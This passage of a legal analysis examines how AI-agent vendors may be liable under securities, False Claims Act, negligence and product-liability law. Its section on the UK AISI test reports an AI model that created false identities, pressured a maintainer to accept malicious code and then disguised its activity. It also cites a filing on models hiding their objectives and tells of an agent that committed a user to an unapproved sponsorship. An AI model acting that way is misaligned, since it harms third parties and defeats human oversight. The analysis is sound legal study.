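Federal law had not displaced either statute by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself; that requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

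A June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

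Depending on its wording, a future federal law might preempt SB 53 but not the Unfair Competition Law, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business and was not written for AI. Preempting SB 53 would reduce a vendor's liability for false safety claims much less than preempting general consumer law would, because consumer law covers more claims and has no good-faith exception.

### Misleading investors

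A false safety claim can also be securities fraud if it affects what investors pay for a company's shares. Under Section 10(b), a misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC must prove intent or recklessness, though for some claims about the sale of securities it only has to prove negligence. It does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Private investors must show both, but courts usually presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market, because the price should reflect the company's public statements.

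Calling a statement an opinion gives only partial protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had written in an offering document that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that an opinion can be misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead if the company never asked a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe our agent's safeguards are effective" may mislead if the company never tested them or left out bad test results.

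### The SolarWinds case

*SEC v. SolarWinds* is the closest precedent for a guardrail claim made to customers and used by investors. SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown.

SolarWinds had told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees access only to the systems they needed. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights they did not need, and that staff often ignored the password rules. One password, "solarwinds123", had been exposed online.

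In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed. The statement could support the claim even though SolarWinds wrote it for customers, because investors could read it too. Security was central to a company selling network software, so its access controls and passwords were material. The SEC had also alleged enough about Brown's knowledge of the problems to support fraud. But the judge treated more general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery.

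The judge also dismissed the claim that the company's risk factors, the section of its filings that lists risks to investors, had been misleading before the attack. SolarWinds had warned plainly that hackers might get into its systems, and he did not require more detail. These warnings did not defeat the claim about employee access, because they did not correct the company's specific statement that this access was limited.

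The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. SolarWinds paid the SEC nothing, though it had agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder suit. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. The 2024 ruling still stands, but other judges do not have to follow it, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. AI vendors are now more likely to face a shareholder suit after a fall in their share price than a case brought by the SEC.

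### Anthropic's risk factors

Anthropic's October 2026 offering document contains unusually broad warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

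These warnings would help Anthropic against investors who complained that it had hidden the general danger, but much less if it had made a specific false claim. Suppose the offering document also said that a person reviews every high-risk action by Anthropic's own agents, when a fifth of them went unreviewed. Section 11 makes a company liable for a material misstatement in an offering document even if the mistake was honest, so Anthropic could be liable for the statement about human review despite its 94 pages of warnings.

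Federal law protects companies that make predictions and attach meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. Courts have a similar doctrine, which also covers only predictions, not statements of present fact. Good warnings could protect Anthropic if it wrote that it expected its safeguards to improve, but not if it wrote "Our safeguards block this attack," because that describes the present.

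A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for allegedly telling them that its risks had not materially changed when it had already found a privacy flaw in its social network. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour inside the company could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls", though Claude models had already got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic published an account of those incidents, so anyone who bought shares afterwards would find it hard to argue that the company concealed them.

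The warnings in an offering document could hurt Anthropic in a consumer case. Few customers read these documents, so a warning there would not correct a misleading advertisement. But a regulator could cite the warning as evidence that Anthropic knew its measurements were becoming less reliable. That would make it harder for the company to defend advertising a precise safety rate without mentioning the problem.

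### Selling to the government

Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money or causes someone else to submit one. An invoice can count as a false claim if the company has misrepresented its compliance with a contract's security requirements. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the misrepresentation must be material to the government's decision to pay, and called this standard demanding. If an agency knew about a violation and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

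"Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can be liable even if it avoided finding out whether its claims were true. A liable company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim that ranged from $14,308 to $28,619 in 2025. A whistleblower can file the suit on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Whistleblower suits matter for guardrails because employees often know that a safeguard has failed long before a customer does.

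MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million over a cybersecurity score it had given the Defense Department. In 2021 it had reported a score of 104 for its compliance with a set of cybersecurity controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it had received a subpoena. The whistleblower's share of the payment was $851,000. An AI vendor would make a similar mistake if it left an old failure rate in a government file after a new test had shown the rate was wrong.

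The Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles the university's research contracts, paid $875,000 in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit without admitting liability. The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a security score of 98 for an imaginary campus-wide computer system, not for the laboratory that did the government's work. The two former members of the university's cybersecurity team who brought the suit received $201,250. A vendor would run a similar risk if it tested its model in an ideal set-up and reported the result as though it applied to a customer's very different set-up.

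Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle Justice Department allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software while falsely saying that the software met recognised security standards. Illumina did not admit liability. The department said that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A former Illumina manager received $1.9 million, or about 19% of the settlement.

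Suppose a federal agency buys the payment agent for 50 offices at $12,000 each per year, a total of $600,000 billed monthly. The vendor knows that the approval check sometimes fails but certifies that no payment leaves without approval. If a court counted the whole price as the government's loss, the vendor would owe $1.8 million for a single year, plus up to $343,000 in penalties on the 12 invoices. That liability to one customer would exceed the $1.2 million annual cost of the separate approval gate. A court might well find a smaller loss, because the agent still did useful work. The vendor could also avoid the liability without building the gate, by telling the agency the check's true failure rate and accepting that the agency might not buy.

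### The White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of safety promises at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports.

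The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The document raises the possibility of turning the steps into law later, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

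Breaking a voluntary promise can still be deceptive. In 2014 the FTC settled with a dozen companies that had claimed to take part in a voluntary US–EU privacy programme after their certifications lapsed. No law required them to join, but they could not falsely tell customers that they were members. The case would be similar if a signatory of the White House accord falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls.

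A signatory that never hires an auditor is harder to sue, because a broken promise is not automatically a false statement. A regulator would have a much better case if the company never intended to keep the promise or continued to imply that it was keeping it. "Robust" is also vague, although the GoDaddy case suggests that the FTC can challenge a general claim when basic protections are missing. The FTC may be reluctant to sue over an accord that the president has praised, but state attorneys general could sue under their own laws.

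The audits may create more liability than the promises do. Suppose an auditor tells the board's committee that an approval step fails, but the company keeps telling investors and federal agencies that the step works. The auditor's report would be strong evidence of the knowledge or recklessness that both securities law and the False Claims Act require. If the report also contradicted a company statement about catastrophic risk, the company would find it very hard to use SB 53's good-faith exception for that statement.

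## Negligence when a guardrail fails

A vendor that fails to take reasonable care can be liable for negligence even if everything it said about its guardrails was true. The claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. For the payment vendor in the earlier example, breach is the easiest element to prove. Damage is the element most likely to defeat the claim, because the customers lost only money.

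### To whom a vendor owes care

In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The Restatement of Torts, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, similarly puts a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats AI as property, so an agent cannot owe this duty and it has to fall on the companies and people behind the agent.

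Customers can usually show a duty of care easily, since the vendor sold them the agent and knew roughly what they would use it for. If third parties are physically hurt, it matters little that they never dealt with the vendor. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick after a wheel collapsed, though he had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and the court held that Buick should have inspected it. A vendor that builds an agent on another company's model is in much the same position.

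Promising a protection can create a further duty. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company that undertakes a service for one party may owe care to a third person if it should recognise that the service is necessary for that person's protection. The company's carelessness in performing the service must have physically harmed the third person. One of three conditions must also hold: the carelessness increased the risk, the company had taken over a duty that its customer owed the third person, or someone relied on the service.

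Suppose a hospital buys an agent that prepares medication orders, and the vendor promises that its own pharmacists will review every unusual dose. The hospital stops doing its own checks, the vendor's pharmacists miss a tenfold overdose, and a patient is injured. The patient has never heard of the vendor, but the hospital relied on the review, and the vendor had taken over part of the hospital's duty to its patients. Without that promise, the hospital would probably have kept its own checks.

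Courts limit this duty to the service the company took on. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had done research on silicones for the implants' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court held that this research was not an undertaking to make the implants safe. An agent vendor could cite the case to argue that a general statement such as "safety is built in" is not an undertaking either. That argument would be weaker for a monitoring service with staff, a price and a description in the contract.

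Section 324A therefore gives vendors some reason to promise less, as deception law does. But a vendor that says nothing still owes ordinary care if its own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. OpenAI was running its agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face, so a claimant could argue that the company owed a duty without finding a promise.

### The Hand formula and the payment agent

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss if one happened (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

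*B* < *P* × *L*

For a precaution that removes only part of the risk, *P* is the reduction in the probability of harm. The payment vendor handles a million payments a year, and a separate approval gate would stop 90 of them from being misdirected, on average. Each misdirected payment costs a customer $30,000, so the gate would prevent $2.7 million of loss a year at a cost of $1.2 million. Because the gate costs less than the harm it would prevent, leaving it out is a breach.

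The result does not depend on precise estimates. The gate would be worth its cost if it stopped more than 40 of the 100 bad payments, or if it stopped 90 and the average loss was more than about $13,300. The formula also limits what the vendor owes. Ten bad payments a year would still get past the gate and cost customers $300,000. If stopping those ten would cost another $500,000, the vendor could reasonably choose not to, and the customers would bear the loss.

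The availability of a cheaper precaution can change whether the vendor is negligent. If all the failures involve new payees, as in the earlier variation on the example, a gate for new payees alone might cost $200,000 and stop the same 90 payments. The vendor would be negligent if it had neither gate, but it would not have to buy the expensive one.

Courts apply the formula to what the vendor knew or should have known beforehand. A vendor that never measured its failure rate could argue that it did not know the gate was worth buying. This defence is weak if 30,000 simulated payments at a dollar each would have revealed the problem, because by the same reasoning the failure to test was also a breach. Juries seldom calculate any of this themselves. Judges usually tell them to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and expert witnesses present the numbers.

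### Industry custom and the vendor's own documents

The vendor might not escape liability by showing that few of its competitors have a separate gate. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio, which would have brought them a weather warning in time to take shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

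Industry custom is still evidence of reasonable care, because a precaution that nobody uses may be impractical and one that many companies use is hard to call unreasonable. Custom among agent products is too uneven to help vendors much. Some products in the AI Agent Index had no documented guardrails, but a claimant can point to the programming agents that ask before sensitive operations to show that approval steps are affordable and that customers will tolerate them.

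A vendor's own documents can hurt its defense more than evidence of its competitors' practices. Test results show what the vendor knew about the guardrail's failure rate, and an email rejecting a proposed safeguard would show that the vendor had considered it. A jury may also treat a company's written safety policy as evidence of what reasonable care required. Breaking the policy is not automatically negligent, though, because the company may have set itself a higher standard than the law does.

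This gives companies a reason not to run tests or write policies, just as the risk of deception claims gives them a reason not to publish failure rates. The law partly offsets this incentive. A company can be negligent for not testing, and US courts generally do not let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it. The payment vendor can therefore install the gate after the first loss without giving its customers proof of earlier negligence.

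### Proposed standards of care for agents

The Hand formula works well for the payment agent because the harm can be measured in money and engineers can describe the missing precaution. It is less obvious what a reasonable vendor should have done when the agent writes emails, negotiates and runs code for days. Some scholars have proposed more specific standards.

Kolt draws on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent must show the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances, and special skills raise the standard. By analogy, courts would expect more of an agent sold specifically for tax work than of a general assistant that fills in a tax form. Kolt warns that well-funded developers might avoid building specialised agents to escape the higher standard, leaving the work to smaller companies with less reliable products.

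Kolt also warns against copying agency law too closely. Under that law, people are usually less responsible for agents they control less, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its software less. Kolt thinks a better starting point is the rule that employers are liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising their workers. Applied to AI, this rule would make it negligent to release an inadequately trained agent or leave it running unsupervised.

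*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, financially significant or legally consequential, or if it affects third parties. The agent must also show users how uncertain its advice is and where the advice came from, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Finally, the developer or deployer must keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals.

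One of Yao's cases is an incident that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A spending cap or a confirmation step would have prevented the commitment, and Yao argues that a vendor or deployer that provided neither may be liable.

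Yao argues that judges and juries would not have to assess a language model's behaviour to apply such a standard, because they could check the code, logs and interface for the required features. This responds to the common objection that they can't assess that behaviour. Mukherjee and Chang similarly use an agent's safety architecture as a stand-in for the care its makers took.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because the presence of a feature doesn't show that it works. The payment agent already has an approval step, and a court that only checked for one would miss the problem. Someone still has to decide whether one failure in 10,000 is too many, which again requires the Hand formula and expert witnesses. Courts manage this in medical cases, where jurors also need help to judge a surgeon's technique. Yao also concedes that users may come to approve everything out of habit and that nobody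 has yet tested the standard against real court decisions. The logging requirement is probably the most useful of the four, since without a log a claimant may be unable to prove anything else. Yao would let courts treat a missing or selective log as evidence against whoever controlled it.

### Proving that the missing guardrail caused the loss

A claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. In ordinary civil cases, the claimant must prove that this is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. This threshold produces odd results when a guardrail stops only some failures. In the figures below, the gate is assumed to cost $1.2 million, and no log shows which payments it would have caught.

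| Bad payments the gate would stop, out of 100 | Loss prevented | Is leaving it out a breach? | Chance that it would have saved a given customer | Can that customer prove causation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $2.7 million | Yes | 90% | Yes |
| 45 | $1.35 million | Yes | 45% | No |
| 30 | $0.9 million | No | 30% | No |

If the gate would have stopped 90 of the payments, all 100 customers could prove causation, including the ten it would not have helped. The vendor would then owe $3 million for failing to prevent $2.7 million of loss. If the gate would have stopped only 45, the vendor might owe nothing, even though it was still careless. Good logs would mostly remove this anomaly by showing how each payment got through.

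The kind of harm must also be foreseeable, and here the unpredictability of agents matters more. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an agent's autonomy obscures what its makers could have foreseen, and Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits software this unpredictable. But courts don't generally require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. Nobody can predict which invoice the payment agent will misread, but misdirected payments are foreseeable, since an approval step is meant to prevent them. Yao accepts that courts could define foreseeability this broadly, but points out that this doesn't tell them how to divide blame among several companies.

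For more unusual behaviour, the date of the incident may decide the case. If an agent had invented false identities to deceive someone in 2024, its vendor could have argued convincingly that nobody expected it. A developer of advanced agents would have much more trouble making that argument after the incidents of summer 2026.

A criminal's deliberate act can relieve an earlier careless party of liability, but usually not if the risk of such an act is why that party's conduct was careless. If a company hired to guard a warehouse leaves the door open, it cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. Vendors know that attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails, as OpenAI admitted when it announced Atlas, so a vendor that took no precautions against these attacks could hardly blame the attacker alone. But a vendor owes only reasonable care, so it is not negligent if a new kind of attack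 gets past filters that were good for their time.

A customer's own carelessness can reduce what it recovers. Suppose a customer switches off approvals for new payees to save time and then loses $30,000. In California, a jury would divide responsibility by percentage. If it put 60% on the customer for changing the setting and 40% on the vendor for giving no clear warning, the customer would recover $12,000. Yao would count a specific, informed decision to accept a risk against the customer, but would not let one click on "autonomous mode" excuse the vendor for everything the agent does afterwards.

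### California's ban on the autonomy defence

A vendor might also argue that the agent acted on its own, so nobody else caused the harm. California has barred this defence since January 1, 2026. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The developer, the vendor and the deployer can still blame one another.

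The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1 in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing the next month found no case in which the defence had succeeded. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would interpret the ban to exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done. In response, legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to preserve other defences, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

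Because of these exceptions, the law has a fairly small effect. Claimants must still prove all four elements of negligence. A vendor may not argue that the agent caused the harm and the vendor didn't, but it may argue that no reasonable vendor could have foreseen what the agent did, using much of the same evidence. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes the bill's author calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail". Baker Botts, a law firm, describes it as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate.

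### Dividing responsibility after the UK test

The July 2026 security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

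In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

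A negligence claim requires damage. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had wrecked equipment at a factory, the factory's owner could have accused both the tester and the developer of carelessness. This leaves aside which country's law would apply and whether anyone could sue a UK government body.

A negligence case against the tester, AISI, would be easier to make. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had no live monitoring built for the test, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Some prompts were misconfigured, which made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI says it had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also says it already used fine-grained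 network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests the burden of using them here would have been small.

AISI describes its configuration as common practice in tests of advanced models. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following common practice would help its defence but would not be conclusive. AISI could also argue that the test had social value and that it had to remove some safeguards to measure what the models could do, although this need explains the lack of filters better than the lack of a monitor.

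The developer's share is harder to assess. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and in some runs it went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. In its later investigation, AISI (2026) treats alignment failures as a contributing cause, but also says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". To prove that Anthropic breached its duty, the factory's owner would need to identify what a reasonable developer would have done differently in training. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, so Anthropic could argue that no developer yet knew how to prevent them. The owner would have a simpler argument against AISI, which is that it should have used network controls, a live monitor and a clearer prompt.

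A jury might therefore put most of the responsibility on the tester. For financial losses such as ruined equipment, California law would let the factory's owner collect the full amount from either the developer or the tester, and whichever one paid could then try to recover the other's share. A developer with 20% of the blame could have to pay the full amount if the tester had no money or was immune from suit. Developers therefore have a reason to check how their testing partners work before giving them a model without its filters. Anthropic reports that the four earlier incidents caused by misconfigured internet access all happened in evaluations built by one outside partner.

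### Why negligence rarely covers lost money

The payment vendor's customers can prove a general duty of care, breach and causation and still lose, because the economic loss rule usually bars recovery in negligence for purely financial loss. If a careless driver hits a van, the van's owner can recover for the damage and for business lost during repairs, but a shop that loses sales because the crash blocked the road cannot recover them.

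The California Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from a gas storage field had lasted for months and driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses lost many of their customers, but they could not sue in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The court was concerned that if it let them sue, it would have no sensible way to limit who else could, since their suppliers and employees had lost money too.

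A second reason for the rule applies when the parties have a contract. They could have agreed in advance who would bear a financial loss, and a negligence claim would let one of them avoid the terms they accepted. The payment vendor's customers would therefore usually have to sue in contract, where a liability cap may limit what they can recover. The gate is clearly worth building under the Hand formula, but negligence law alone would probably not make the vendor pay for leaving it out.

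A negligence claim is harder to win when the only loss is data. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the company has lost something valuable, but the disks are undamaged. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeals court held that the loss of a database was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy. The court was interpreting a contract, not applying negligence law, but a vendor would still cite the ruling. If the agent had instead ruined the servers by overheating them, the company would have ordinary property damage and a much stronger claim.

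Courts have disagreed about whether the economic loss rule bars negligence claims over stolen data. In *Sovereign Bank v. BJ's Wholesale Club* (2008), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law held that the rule barred a bank from recovering its costs after thieves took card details from a retailer. Ten years later, in *Dittman v. UPMC*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue a hospital group over stolen personal data. It reasoned that an employer that collects such data has a duty, independent of any contract, to protect it. A vendor whose agent holds its users' passwords and bank details could face a similar argument.

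California also makes an exception if the two sides have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor in negligence for income it said it had lost because the contractor took too long to renovate its premises, even though the landlord had hired the contractor. The work was meant to benefit the restaurant, and the loss was easy to foresee. A supplier that went unpaid because of the payment agent could try this argument, but its customer would still owe it the money, so a court might see no need for a second remedy.

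### Negligent misrepresentation and the Air Canada chatbot

A customer that relied on a false statement may also recover purely financial loss by suing for negligent misrepresentation. As Yao summarises the Restatement, the customer must show that a business supplied false information for someone else's guidance without taking reasonable care, and that the customer justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Lawyers, auditors and surveyors often face such claims, because bad advice usually costs people money without injuring them.

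The best-known case involving a chatbot, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a small claim over an airfare. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline did not allow this, and it refused to refund the difference.

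The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found for Moffatt. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* explains that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and breached it by not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had provided a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal found that Moffatt was justified in relying on the chatbot's answer. Business Law Today reports that consumers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another. The damages were C$650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*), and interest and fees raised the total to C$812.02.

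Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, and California's legislators later cited the argument as a reason for AB 316. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* notes that the airline never gave the tribunal a copy. A defendant that submitted its terms might have done better on that point.

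The case has little authority because the tribunal is not a court and its decisions do not bind US judges. Law professor Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), though he expected many similar disputes. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used AI. But the reasoning is conventional, and a US court could reach the same result without making new law.

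A claim over a guardrail would have the same elements as Moffatt's, though it would concern what the vendor said about the agent rather than what a chatbot said about fares. "No payment leaves without approval" is a statement of present fact, which the vendor published to guide buyers. If the vendor had never tested the approval check, it had no reasonable grounds for the statement. A customer that read it, cancelled its own manual checks and lost $30,000 would have a good claim, unless the contract ruled it out.

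Third parties would rarely qualify, because they usually haven't seen the vendor's statements. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a case about a careless audit, the California Supreme Court limited these claims to people the defendant meant to influence. Each customer must also prove that it relied on the statement. If 30 of the payment vendor's 100 injured customers could prove this, the vendor would owe $900,000 a year, which is still less than the cost of the gate. The vendor could also avoid similar claims from future customers by publishing the true failure rate.

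## Product liability and the Tesla Autopilot cases

Someone injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving carelessness or having seen any of its advertising. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and awarded $243 million against the company. This is the closest decided case to that of an AI agent whose vendor overstates what the agent can do unsupervised.

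### Defective designs, missing warnings and false claims

A product has a design defect if it is unsafe even when built exactly as intended. Florida law governed the Tesla case, and Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the state's two tests for design defects in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in any intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

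Unlike negligence, strict product liability depends on the product rather than the company's conduct, so a vendor that tested its agent carefully could still be liable for a defect. In design cases, however, comparing a product with a safer alternative involves much the same weighing of cost against harm as the Hand formula, and Gabison and Xian note that this inquiry can resemble one into negligence. California makes design cases easier for claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

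A well-designed product can still be defective if its warnings are inadequate. In Florida, the claimant must show that the inadequate warning caused the injury, and a maker need not warn of dangers that are obvious or that the user already knows about.

Under section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller can also be liable for physical harm caused by a false public statement about its product, even if it honestly and reasonably believed the statement. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the makers of a golf-training device had printed "Completely safe ball will not hit player" on the packaging. The ball hit a 13-year-old boy in the head and caused brain damage. The California Supreme Court held the makers liable and refused to treat the claim as puffery. An agent vendor that made an equally absolute safety claim could also be liable if someone relied on it and was hurt. But the Restatement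 leaves open whether section 402B covers bystanders.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Carelessness needed? | Reliance on a statement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm | No | No |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | Inadequate warnings caused the harm | No | No, but a user who never read the warnings may lose |
| Seller's misrepresentation | A false public statement of material fact led to the harm | No | Yes |
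| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused the harm | Yes | No |

### What an alternative design means for an agent

Suppose the hospital agent in the earlier example orders a tenfold overdose that injures a patient. The patient's lawyers could propose a separate program that blocks any dose above a set maximum. An expert could explain how the program works, estimate its cost and use the logs to show that it would have blocked the order.

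It is harder to propose an alternative for the trained model itself, because no single line of code produced the overdose. The lawyers would have to argue that the developer should have used different training data, rewarded different behaviour or chosen another model. The vendor could reply that retraining might have made the model worse at something else.

Software does have one advantage over cars as evidence, because an expert can repeat the event. If the vendor's model produces the overdose in 40 of 1,000 runs of the same order and an alternative model does so in two, the alternative avoids 95% of the failures. The vendor could object that models may behave differently in tests. The alternative must also have been feasible when the vendor built its product. Florida judges a design by the technical knowledge available at that time, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber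 of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) stresses in support of Tesla, so a safer model released a year later would prove little by itself.

The easiest alternative design to prove is a guardrail the vendor has already built. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that has filters and rate limits but leaves them off by default because they reduce engagement. After a serious injury, the company could hardly claim that it couldn't have built them. An agent vendor that ships its product with the approval step turned off would have the same problem.

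Most agent cases will probably involve design defects rather than manufacturing defects, because customers who run the same version of an agent share its faults. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Judge Bloom rejected this because a manufacturing defect makes one unit differ from the intended design, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that this car's software differed from its intended design.

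### Whether an agent is a product

Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, but includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. An AI agent is intangible and usually runs on the vendor's servers, so a vendor can argue that it sells a service.

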